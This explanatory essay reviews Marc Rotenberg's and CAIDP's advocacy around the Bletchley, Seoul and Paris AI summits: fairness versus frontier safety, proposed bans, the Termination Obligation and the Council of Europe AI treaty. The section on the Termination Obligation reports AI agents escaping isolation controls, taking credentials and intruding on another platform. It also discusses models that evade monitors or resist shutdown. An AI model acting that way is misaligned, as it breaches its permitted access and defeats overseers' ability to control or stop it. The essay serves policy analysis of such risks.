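# Marc Rotenberg and the Center for AI and Digital Policy on the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI Summits

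## Rotenberg, CAIDP and the three summits

Marc Rotenberg is an American lawyer and the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that judges AI policy by human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments met at three international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Rotenberg and CAIDP wrote most about the first. The British hosts wanted to discuss severe dangers from the most advanced AI systems, while CAIDP wanted the meeting to address fairness in the systems that already help decide who gets a loan or a job. It also asked for bans on some kinds of AI.

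Rotenberg came to AI from privacy law. According to Georgetown Law, after Stanford Law School he became counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where he specialised in law and technology. He later co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research organisation in Washington, and co-wrote several leading casebooks on privacy law. He has testified before Congress more than 60 times and written more than 100 amicus briefs, which outsiders submit to help a court decide a case. He was treating automated decisions as a matter of individual rights long before the summits. In a 2016 piece for the New York Times, excerpted in CAIDP's *Commentaries*, he wrote that the impact of algorithms ran "from jobs and credit to housing and criminal justice".

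Rotenberg's slides for a talk in Toronto in May 2026 give his current title as executive director and founder (Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*). Georgetown's profile lists him as president, but Merve Hickok now holds that office, and CAIDP lists both of them on its board. Hickok and Rotenberg published an article on the coming Bletchley summit with the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, on 27 September 2023. CAIDP as an organisation wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 16 October. Rotenberg published a post of his own on the blog of a computing journal, *Communications of the ACM*, four days after the summit closed. No title on CAIDP's list of their publications names the Seoul or the Paris summit, and there is little record of their views on those two meetings.

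Rotenberg founded CAIDP in 2020. It trains people in AI policy, advises bodies such as the Council of Europe and the OECD, and publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index, an annual comparison of national AI policies. The first edition rated 30 countries, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025); the sixth, published in 2026, rates 90 and is 1,739 pages long. CAIDP's researchers score each country on twelve metrics and sort the countries into five tiers. They check, for example, whether a government has endorsed and implemented the OECD AI Principles (intergovernmental guidelines from 2019), whether an independent agency oversees AI, and whether people can find out how an algorithm reached a decision. Rotenberg says a country cannot reach the top tier if it shuts out civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as rights groups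 and trade unions.

Four of the twelve metrics record only whether a government has endorsed an international text. This makes the Index easy to check but probably somewhat generous to governments that sign such texts and then do little. None of the twelve covers testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain's work on such testing did not stop it from rising from the second tier in the 2022 edition to the first by 2026, and Rotenberg listed its AI Safety Institute and its hosting of the summit among its strengths.

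Much of CAIDP's other work consists of letters, comments and complaints to public bodies. In November 2021, well before Bletchley, it asked British ministers to withdraw a proposal to remove Article 22, the provision of data protection law that protects people from fully automated decisions. A year later it urged Parliament to align British rules with those of other countries, because AI systems and data cross borders. Both statements appear in *UK AI Summit*, CAIDP's web page on the Bletchley meeting. In the United States, CAIDP filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission in August 2023 about the video-call company Zoom's use of machine learning, and in July 2026 it joined a court brief defending a California law on training data transparency.

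### The Universal Guidelines for AI

The Universal Guidelines for AI, the standard that CAIDP put to the Bletchley hosts, are older than CAIDP. Their supporters announced them in Brussels on 23 October 2018, during the annual conference of the world's data protection commissioners, the officials who enforce privacy law. Rotenberg was then president of EPIC, and his OECD profile, *Marc Rotenberg*, credits him with helping to draft them. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reports endorsements from more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. EPIC also called the Guidelines the first human rights framework for AI, but that is open to doubt because the drafters' references include the Toronto Declaration, a statement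 on equality and machine learning from earlier that year.

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the text as the civil society coalition behind it published it, contains twelve principles. They open with two rights that belong to individuals:

- to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors and the logic behind it;
- to have a person make the final determination.

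Seven duties then fall on the institutions that build or use AI:

- to make publicly known which institution is responsible for a system;
- to keep unfair bias and unlawful discrimination out of its decisions;
- to evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and to answer for what it decides;
- to ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid;
- to establish where the data came from and whether it is good enough;
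- to assess and control risks to public safety where AI directs physical devices;
- to secure systems against cyberattack.

The next two principles prohibit secret profiling and general-purpose scores that a national government assigns to its citizens. The last is the Termination Obligation, a duty to shut down a system that humans can no longer control.

The Public Voice qualified some of these in an explanatory memorandum. It conceded that nobody could insert a human decision before each action of a self-driving car, so in that case the right to human determination means that a person must assess the outcome when the system fails. Similarly, an individual may be unable to interpret the explanation of a particular decision, but the institution must still make sure that an explanation is possible. The duty to evaluate is stricter. According to the memorandum, the main purpose of evaluation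 is to decide whether a system should exist at all, and a project should not go ahead if it shows substantial risks to public safety or security.

The drafters limited the Guidelines to systems that affect people's rights, and they drew heavily on data protection law, which starts from the individual whose information an institution holds. But the Guidelines also cover physical safety, cyberattack and the loss of human control. CAIDP could therefore ask the Bletchley hosts for a wider agenda without arguing that the hosts' worries were misplaced. The Guidelines have no legal force by themselves. The drafters wanted governments to adopt them in national law and international agreements, and a summit was one place to ask for that.

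### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

None of the three summits produced law. Governments signed declarations of shared intention, which no court can enforce. AI companies made voluntary pledges about their own conduct, and a company that breaks one risks its reputation but faces no penalty. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the AI treaty that CAIDP supports and opened it for signature in September 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits.

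The United Kingdom held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War. Its subject was frontier AI. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They singled out two dangers. One was misuse, for example by someone who uses a model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to act in line with human intentions. Bias, misinformation and mass automation they left to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy. The summit had five objectives:

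1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
2. a process for international collaboration on frontier safety;
3. measures that individual organisations should take;
4. joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do, and new standards;
5. a demonstration of how safe development would let AI do good around the world.

Rights, discrimination and democracy appear in none of the five, and CAIDP's quarrel with the summit began there.

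The organisers had planned for around 100 participants. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A list of 111 governments and organisations, which the Financial Times published shortly before the event and CAIDP reproduced, includes OpenAI, the Chinese company Tencent and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, but not CAIDP. The first day consisted of roundtables. On the second, Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

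At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration. Within days, the lawyer Eoghan O'Keeffe called it non-binding and voluntary (O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*). In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories resolved to identify frontier risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and develop policies suited to their own legal systems. They also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The UK launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models.

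A smaller group went further on testing. Ten countries, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took part in the session described in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments committed to developing state-led evaluation, and the companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to.

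South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the next meeting, a smaller one that its organisers billed as a "mini summit", on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme gave the leaders' session the theme of an "innovative and inclusive future", but also set aside time for some participants to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. They annexed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. All three texts are declarations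 in the sense above, and appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Companies made a separate pledge in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced on the opening day that sixteen firms had promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, saw some merit in the complaint that the new themes had diluted what made Bletchley unusual. But in *The AI Seoul Summit* they also found real progress on safety, chiefly the growth of a network of government safety institutes.

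France, with India as co-chair, held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, at the end of a week of scientific and cultural events. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed three aims: wide access to safe and reliable AI, less environmental damage from AI, and effective and inclusive global governance. Safety fell under at most one or two of the summit's five themes (AI for public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance). More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable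 Artificial intelligence* (2025), officials preparing the European Union's signature classed the statement as a non-binding instrument.

Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, interpreted the change of name from "safety" to "action" as a shift in purpose towards adopting AI and investing in it. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its own AI sector. Safety was discussed mostly at side events and in the first full International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's group had released a week before. Caroli noted that many of the companies that signed the Seoul pledge had kept it, but on the summit's stage they talked about new products. In his speech, President Emmanuel Macron described a European model for AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. He left out the fundamental rights and trustworthiness on which the European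 Union had built its AI law.

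## Frontier safety, fairness and who takes part

CAIDP's disagreement with British AI policy began before the summit. By 2022 the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), ministers told existing regulators to govern AI with a light touch at the point of use, and avoided regulating the technology itself. For example, a financial regulator could investigate a bank's use of AI, but no regulator was responsible for the underlying model.

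CAIDP objected to this in a letter to The Economist, agreeing with the magazine that Britain's "light-touch" approach was unlikely to make AI safe and reliable. CAIDP's copy of the letter is undated, but it was probably written in the spring or summer of 2023. Britain's AI minister wrote to The Economist that May to dispute the same phrase, according to the investors' blog Air Street Press, and by late September Hickok and Rotenberg were referring to their earlier warning about the "light touch".

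The evidence in the letter came from CAIDP's Index of national AI policies. CAIDP had found that countries favour more regulation as they better understand the uses of AI, citing the European Union, China and the United States. The American example was the weakest, since it consisted mostly of statements and plans: a remark by President Biden that companies should not release unsafe AI products, a White House call for an AI bill of rights, and a joint declaration by federal agencies on enforcement against biased systems. The Economist had proposed regulation based on principles, and CAIDP offered the Universal Guidelines for AI as a ready-made set.

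### Three conditions for the summit

In *The UK AI Summit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Hickok and Rotenberg applied the same criticism to the summit. They argued that Britain and the United States had led the world on AI norms in 2019, when both backed the OECD AI Principles, but had since let the European Union overtake them. Sunak liked to call the two countries the world's "foremost AI democratic powers", and Hickok and Rotenberg asked for a summit that fit that description.

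Hickok and Rotenberg wanted the summit, first of all, to include the people whom AI affects. Sunak's early announcement had included statements only from the heads of technology companies, and his plans seemed to give academics and civil society a marginal role. Hickok and Rotenberg thought Washington had set a better example. The White House had also met the chief executives, but it then quickly consulted civil society and labour leaders. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had invited union and civil rights leaders to his first forum on AI, though Hickok and Rotenberg conceded that it took place behind closed doors.

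Their next condition was that safety should not crowd out fairness. They said Sunak was right to want an international framework for safe AI. "Mitigating risk is a top priority," they wrote, but they gave equal weight to ensuring that AI systems treat people fairly, that someone is accountable for them, that people can contest adverse decisions, and that transparency gives people useful information. They feared that governments rushing to address existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, would ignore how AI was already affecting decisions on housing, credit, jobs, education and criminal justice. They suggested that Sunak add algorithmic bias, equity and accountability to the agenda.

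Last, they asked that human rights and democratic values stay central, because some solutions to AI's problems "do not favor democratic outcomes". As part of this condition, they requested bans on certain uses of AI and warned about identity checks.

Hickok and Rotenberg wrote that countries emphasising safety and security were also starting to require people to identify themselves before using an AI system. A company that knows who its users are can trace someone who asked for help with a cyberattack, but it also acquires a large new store of personal data. Hickok and Rotenberg pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, favoured identity requirements while arguing against regulation of their own AI services. Altman also had a company that wanted to build a global biometric database from eye scans. If governments followed this course, the public would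 have to hand over biometric data while AI systems went unregulated.

Hickok and Rotenberg preferred privacy-enhancing technology, which lets a service function with little or no personal data. For example, a cryptographic proof can show that a user is over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth. The British and American governments had already begun work on such technology. Hickok and Rotenberg wanted governments to encourage it and drop identification requirements altogether.

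This was a warning about where safety policy might lead, not a criticism of anything proposed at Bletchley. None of the summit's five objectives mentions identity checks, and Hickok and Rotenberg named no country that had introduced them. They also did not mention that a check that protects ordinary users' anonymity makes it harder to find the person behind an attack. Still, the warning gives a reason to have privacy lawyers present when officials discuss misuse, because people who work on weapons risks may not notice how a safeguard affects everyone else.

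### Rotenberg and the safety camp

Rotenberg had publicly joined people who worry about advanced AI six months earlier, which makes it hard to read all this as an attack on them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, lists Rotenberg among the signatories, with his CAIDP affiliation. The letter is best known for its question about losing control of civilisation, but it also raised propaganda and the loss of jobs, and it asked for outside audits, liability for harm and new regulators, so a privacy lawyer could sign it without changing his views.

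Three years later, Rotenberg did much the same with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose website lists him as an individual endorser and CAIDP as an endorsing organisation. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, dates the coalition behind it to 4 March 2026. The coalition is unusually mixed, with endorsers including Yoshua Bengio, the American Federation of Teachers and Steve Bannon, once chief strategist to President Trump. The declaration calls for an off-switch in powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It also includes rights that Rotenberg had worked on for decades, such as the right to see, correct and delete one's personal data, including data in AI training sets.

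Rotenberg has put his name to stricter measures on advanced AI than the Bletchley hosts ever proposed. Their objectives included neither a pause nor a ban. He disagreed with them about what else belonged on the agenda. A signature shows support for a text as a whole, though, and is weak evidence of how much weight the signatory gives to each clause.

### A biased lender and a dangerous model

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with software trained on its past decisions. If its staff used to turn down people from certain neighbourhoods, the software may mark down applicants from those neighbourhoods, and someone with a sound income is refused a loan because of where she lives. Now suppose a frontier model gives a user practical help in making a biological weapon.

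Bletchley's objectives cover the second case. The organisers singled out this kind of misuse as one of two dangers, and the first roundtable in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) dealt with it. The objectives also included research into how to test a model for such abilities.

The lender's software falls outside the summit's scope because it is what the organisers called narrow AI, a system for a single task, and they included narrow systems only where these might have dangerous capabilities. The applicant's case would stay off the agenda even if the lender switched to a frontier model, because the UK government left bias and discrimination to other processes whether they arose "at the frontier" or not.

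Under the fairness agenda, the lender would have to check its system for discrimination and answer for the results. She could find out which factors had counted against her and contest the refusal. These measures would do little about the weapon. The people an attack might kill have received no decision to contest, and an explanation of the model's answer would come too late for them. They need someone to test the model and, if necessary, keep it off the market. The two agendas protect different people by different means, so progress on one can't replace progress on the other.

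The organisers' own definition of AI safety was wide enough to include fairness, so they had to defend their narrow agenda as a decision about priorities. They noted that the term had no agreed definition, and defined it as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including economic harms to individuals, which would cover the loan applicant. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, had urged the government to define AI safety broadly. It classed discrimination in the sifting of job applications as an accidental harm, alongside crashes of self-driving cars.

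### Who was in the room

CAIDP raised participation again in its letter to Sunak of 16 October. It wrote that civil society groups and independent academics must take part alongside ministers and chief executives, both in British AI strategy and in the next steps after the summit, and "should not be relegated to fringe events". CAIDP argued that public participation is central to democratic legitimacy.

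The phrase probably alludes to the AI Fringe (2023), a series of events in London and elsewhere in Britain from 30 October to 3 November. Its organisers wanted to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety and give a platform to communities historically left out of such discussions. Before the summit, the government had also arranged four workshops with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had held a roundtable with civil society groups. These events gave outsiders ways to be heard, but CAIDP was asking for a place in the summit itself.

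Matt Clifford, one of the summit's main planners, attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. In a post quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he wrote that having about 100 places meant "very tough decisions about invitations". He wanted companies building potentially dangerous systems to attend so that others could scrutinise them. The venue and the wish for focus explain the meeting's size, but they left open who should be invited.

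CAIDP is not on the final list of attending bodies that the UK government issued on 31 October, or on the earlier list in the Financial Times. The final list has 46 entries under academia and civil society, and about 40 companies and other industry bodies. The 46 include the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute (a critic of the large technology companies) and the African Commission on Human and People's Rights. Many of the rest are universities and research institutes. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked for a summit that reflected the people AI affects, including marginalised communities. The list includes some advocates for these people but no trade unions. CAIDP's absence is weaker evidence of a gap in representation than the absence of unions, because groups with views similar to CAIDP's were on the list.

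Other organisations made the complaint more sharply. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Connected by Data (a British campaign group), the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO were among those who signed it. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" dominated by a few powerful companies. Like Rotenberg, they pointed to present harms, giving the similar examples of workers who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision and people whom lenders profile unfairly by identity or postcode.

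On advanced AI, though, their tone was different. They described the summit as "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, whereas Hickok and Rotenberg had called reducing risk a top priority. Neither Cantwell-Corn's announcement nor the Computer Weekly report names CAIDP or Rotenberg as a signatory, but both list only some of the signatories, so it is unclear whether either signed.

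The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which civil society attendees issued from the summit on 1 November, has twelve signatories. Neither CAIDP nor Rotenberg attended the summit, and neither signed the statement. The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws, and then to add independent testing, legal liability and power for regulators to punish. They wanted AI research to be free of industry influence and to examine systems where people use them as well as in the laboratory. They also acknowledged that they were a small group and could not speak for all the communities that AI affects.

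Both groups argued that dealing with today's harms prepares a society for later ones. This claim is stronger than that of Hickok and Rotenberg, who asked only that governments attend to both. The argument is persuasive for general tools such as liability and independent audits, but less so for weapons, since a regulator that has learned to find bias in loan decisions still has to learn how to test a model for knowledge of pathogens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, still signed the communique, so the safety and fairness camps were less divided than they appeared in the open letter.

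### The case for a narrow summit

The organisers defended their agenda on the grounds that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 group of rich democracies and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, were already working on other harms. They meant the summit to add to that work without repeating it. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, British officials likewise cite these forums to justify a separate conversation on frontier safety.

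This answer to Rotenberg is fairly good on international policy but poor on domestic policy. The Council of Europe was preparing the AI treaty that CAIDP supported. But for domestic policy, the organisers pointed to the government's white paper on AI regulation, which set out the same light-touch approach that CAIDP had criticised in The Economist. Rotenberg already thought this policy inadequate, and the British loan applicant would in effect have to rely on it.

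Defenders of the summit also argued that a limited agenda could win wide agreement. The UK government told Parliament that the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration represented a majority of the world's population and economy. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended China's invitation in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government. He wrote that rules would not be global unless China signed them, and that excluding China would not slow its AI development. He thought critics were comparing Bletchley with an ideal summit that nobody had offered to hold.

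Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was even more enthusiastic. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called it a major diplomatic achievement that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a commitment to test models before release. That overstates it, because those four countries joined only the more general Declaration. A smaller group of governments, which Martin described as a western subset, made the agreement on testing.

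Putting fairness on the agenda, for example through a roundtable on biased lending, would probably not have driven away China or anyone else. In the Declaration as the UK government published it, China and the other signatories agreed that human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy all need attention. The defence is stronger against Hickok and Rotenberg's third condition. China would have found it much harder to attend a summit that centred on democratic values and asked governments to give up mass surveillance. Hickok and Rotenberg did not say whether they would have accepted a smaller summit of democracies in return.

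Even the invited guests disagreed about the summit's scope. Cuéllar reported that some delegates urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and disruption to jobs, and that few denied the importance of these problems. Martin supported the summit but shared some of this concern. Governments have limited capacity, and he recalled that they had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that too much talk of existential risk could lead them to repeat the mistake. But he also thought that AI's dangers were largely separate problems with separate remedies, which is a reason to give fairness serious attention, though not necessarily at Bletchley.

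## Banned systems, the duty to terminate, and binding law

Rotenberg and CAIDP wanted hard rules as well as a wider agenda for Bletchley. A wider agenda alone would have changed what governments discussed without requiring anyone to act differently afterwards. Hickok and Rotenberg asked Britain to ban several uses of AI. In its letter to Sunak, CAIDP also called for bans and asked the summit to endorse a duty to shut down any system that humans can no longer control. Outside the summits, CAIDP was campaigning for the AI treaty.

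Rotenberg argued in 2024 that appeals for "ethical" or "responsible" AI were not enough. Law, in his view, starts from the protection of fundamental rights and, in a democracy, comes out of public debate. He admitted that legal language is imprecise, that technology changes quickly and that powerful companies will resist limits. He also feared that promoters of new technology would claim that established rights, such as privacy, must change to accommodate it.

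### Five uses to ban

Two of the five uses that Hickok and Rotenberg named in their Council on Foreign Relations article, social scoring and mass surveillance, came from the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted it in November 2021. In social scoring, a government rates people by how well they comply with its norms. Britain had endorsed the Recommendation, so Hickok and Rotenberg were asking it to write into domestic law what it had already accepted internationally. They added three more:

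- biometric categorisation, which uses faces or other bodily data to sort people into groups, for example by ethnicity;
- predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them;
- emotion detection, which infers people's feelings from signs such as facial expressions or tone of voice.

UNESCO's Recommendation has no legal force. Rotenberg observed that many of the countries that endorsed it went on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and he gave China's social credit system as an example. Courts could at least enforce a ban in domestic law.

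CAIDP had also pressed for the three additional bans during the debate over the European Union's AI Act, and it wanted them to bind companies as well as public authorities. It got part of what it wanted. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) says the final Act forbids emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, and predictive policing only when it relies solely on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics. The European ban would therefore not cover a shop that reads its customers' moods from their faces, but the ban that Hickok and Rotenberg proposed for Britain would.

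Under risk management, an operator may use a system but must test it, monitor it and correct its faults. Christabel Randolph, CAIDP's associate director, and Rotenberg used examples from product safety to argue that some systems should be banned instead. American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and later banned powdered medical gloves. Randolph and Rotenberg also argued that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in a "no go", as they said environmental assessments routinely can. The environmental comparison is shaky, since American federal law requires agencies to study the harm a project would do but does not require them to cancel it.

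The comparison with lawn darts also has a limit. Any inspector can recognise a lawn dart, but "predictive policing" could mean anything from a map of last month's burglaries to a risk score for a named person. A ban needs a definition, and legislators can bargain over the definition until the ban covers very little.

The Public Voice gave a better reason in its memorandum on the Universal Guidelines. It conceded that competition and regulation might restrain a private company's scoring system. Nothing comparable restrains a government that scores its own citizens, so the drafters wanted to prohibit government scoring outright. This argument also applies to mass surveillance and to much predictive policing, where the state is also the operator. It is a weaker reason to ban emotion detection by an employer, because a regulator could step in. CAIDP's other argument supports that ban better.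 In the European debate, it had classed such systems as pseudoscientific and discriminatory, and if a system cannot measure what its seller claims, a regulator has no sound version to allow.

### The Termination Obligation

In its letter to Sunak, CAIDP argued for both bans and control. It cited a former UN human rights chief's call for a moratorium on AI that violates human rights, and the computer scientists who had urged a pause on advanced systems. It wanted the summit to endorse the Termination Obligation as "one concrete outcome".

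Under the Guidelines, as The Public Voice published them, the duty falls on whichever institution "established" the AI system. It has an "affirmative obligation" to shut the system down once humans can no longer control it. "Affirmative" means that the institution must act without waiting for a complaint or an order. The memorandum defines institutions as the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI. Its drafters preferred "institution" to "organisation" because it suggested permanent, continuing duties.

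Taken literally, the duty to terminate is impossible to meet for a system that is entirely beyond control, because switching a system off is a form of control. The duty makes sense only when people can no longer direct what a system does but can still delete it or cut its power.

An earlier draft from EPIC would have applied the duty sooner, requiring an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". The drafters later narrowed the duty in two ways: it would apply only once control had been lost, and the control in question became human control in general rather than the institution's own.

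The duty to terminate is easiest to carry out when a model runs only on its maker's servers, because the company that owes the duty can stop those servers itself. But it has to notice the problem in time, and the system may already have done damage elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolation controls, obtained credentials and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not publicly connect the intrusion to its own systems for four days, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026). Shutting the agents down could have stopped them going further, but OpenAI would still have had to revoke the credentials and rebuild the compromised infrastructure.

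If the maker has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and people around the world have copied them, the maker can delete only its own copy. Under the memorandum, those who deploy AI count as institutions, so each one that runs a copy would have the duty to terminate that copy. This is coherent, but it is weak in practice because the operator most likely to cause harm is also the least likely to comply.

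The final wording of the Termination Obligation may not apply to open-weight models, since humans still control each copy. Under the draft wording, a company about to publish a model's weights would arguably have had to terminate the model instead, because the company was about to lose control of it. Action on open-weight models is useful before release, so the Guidelines' separate duty to evaluate a system before deployment is more useful for them than the Termination Obligation.

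Control is often divided. A hospital might build an agent on a company's model and give it hospital passwords and access to patient records. The company can cut off the model but cannot see everything the agent is doing, and the hospital can revoke the passwords but cannot alter the model. Both have "established" something, but the Guidelines do not specify how they should share the duty, or whether "the system" is the hospital's agent or the model that thousands of other customers also use. The sensible interpretation is that the duty requires stopping the smallest thing that is out of control, first by ending the agent's session and revoking its passwords, and shutting down the whole model only if that fails.

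### Who decides, and who can order a shutdown

The Guidelines do not specify who decides when humans have lost control, so the decision falls to the institution itself, which knows the system best but also has the most to lose from shutting it down. Even an honest company will often find this hard to judge, because control can weaken gradually. For example, a model might almost always follow its instructions but occasionally evade its monitors.

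Randolph and Rotenberg came closest to an answer in 2024, when they wrote that governments' AI safety institutes must be prepared to prohibit the deployment of unsafe systems. That would have been a large step, since Britain's institute then relied on companies' goodwill for any access to their models. They also cited Biden administration guidance that told federal agencies to decommission AI systems that affected safety or rights and failed to meet minimum practices. That test is easier to apply than the Termination Obligation, because an inspector can check whether an agency followed the required practices, while deciding whether humans still control a system takes judgement.

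American politicians have since proposed giving the government this power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and a similar bill from Senator John Kennedy failed on the Senate floor in September. The bills would make developers maintain a way to slow or stop their systems and would let agencies order its use in an emergency. Also in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's administration to draft safety recommendations that include a kill switch for frontier models.

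David Kertai of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects that a remote shutdown mechanism would be a prime target for hackers, who might break into it or forge an official order. He adds that it would do little about open-weight models and would make foreign customers distrust American AI. Those customers had already seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

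The best reply to Kertai builds on his own concessions. He accepts that an emergency brake would be useful if officials had identified a dangerous system and stopping it would end the threat. He also notes that companies can already build tools to shut down their own services. Hackers have reason to attack those tools wherever they exist, whether or not Congress passes a law. Under the Termination Obligation, the company would keep its own controls and the law would oblige it to use them, so the government would not need a switch. As for trust, the Anthropic case shows that Washington could interrupt a service without any of these bills, and a law with clear conditions might make such orders more predictable.

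This reply does not answer Kertai's point about open-weight models or solve the problem of a system that resists termination. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that companies were building kill switches, but that researchers did not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. A legal duty to terminate does little good if the company discovers only in an emergency that its switch does not work.

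### The AI treaty

A summit's endorsement of the Termination Obligation would not have created a legal duty. When companies made their pledges at Seoul, Fortune (2024) wrote that the talks would have limited effect without strict legal provisions. CAIDP looked to the Council of Europe for binding law.

CAIDP had contributed to the Council of Europe's work on AI for more than two years when, in January 2023, the committee negotiating the treaty shut civil society groups out of its drafting group. CAIDP protested together with AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials. Hickok, Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, the director of CAIDP Europe, published an article titled *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. CAIDP later complained about participation at Bletchley too. It disliked that summit's agenda, but it had already made the same complaint against an organisation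 whose aims it shared, so the complaint was not just a way to attack the summit.

The treaty requires each state or organisation that ratifies it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. Among other things, each must adopt measures on equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, assess and reduce risks, and set up independent oversight. Where a system may significantly affect human rights, people must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. The applicant turned down by a biased lender would need these remedies.

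How much they would help her depends on who the lender is. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's main obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the European Union said it would apply the obligations through its AI Act. Britain has signed the treaty but has not declared which option it would take, so it is unclear what a British applicant would gain from ratification.

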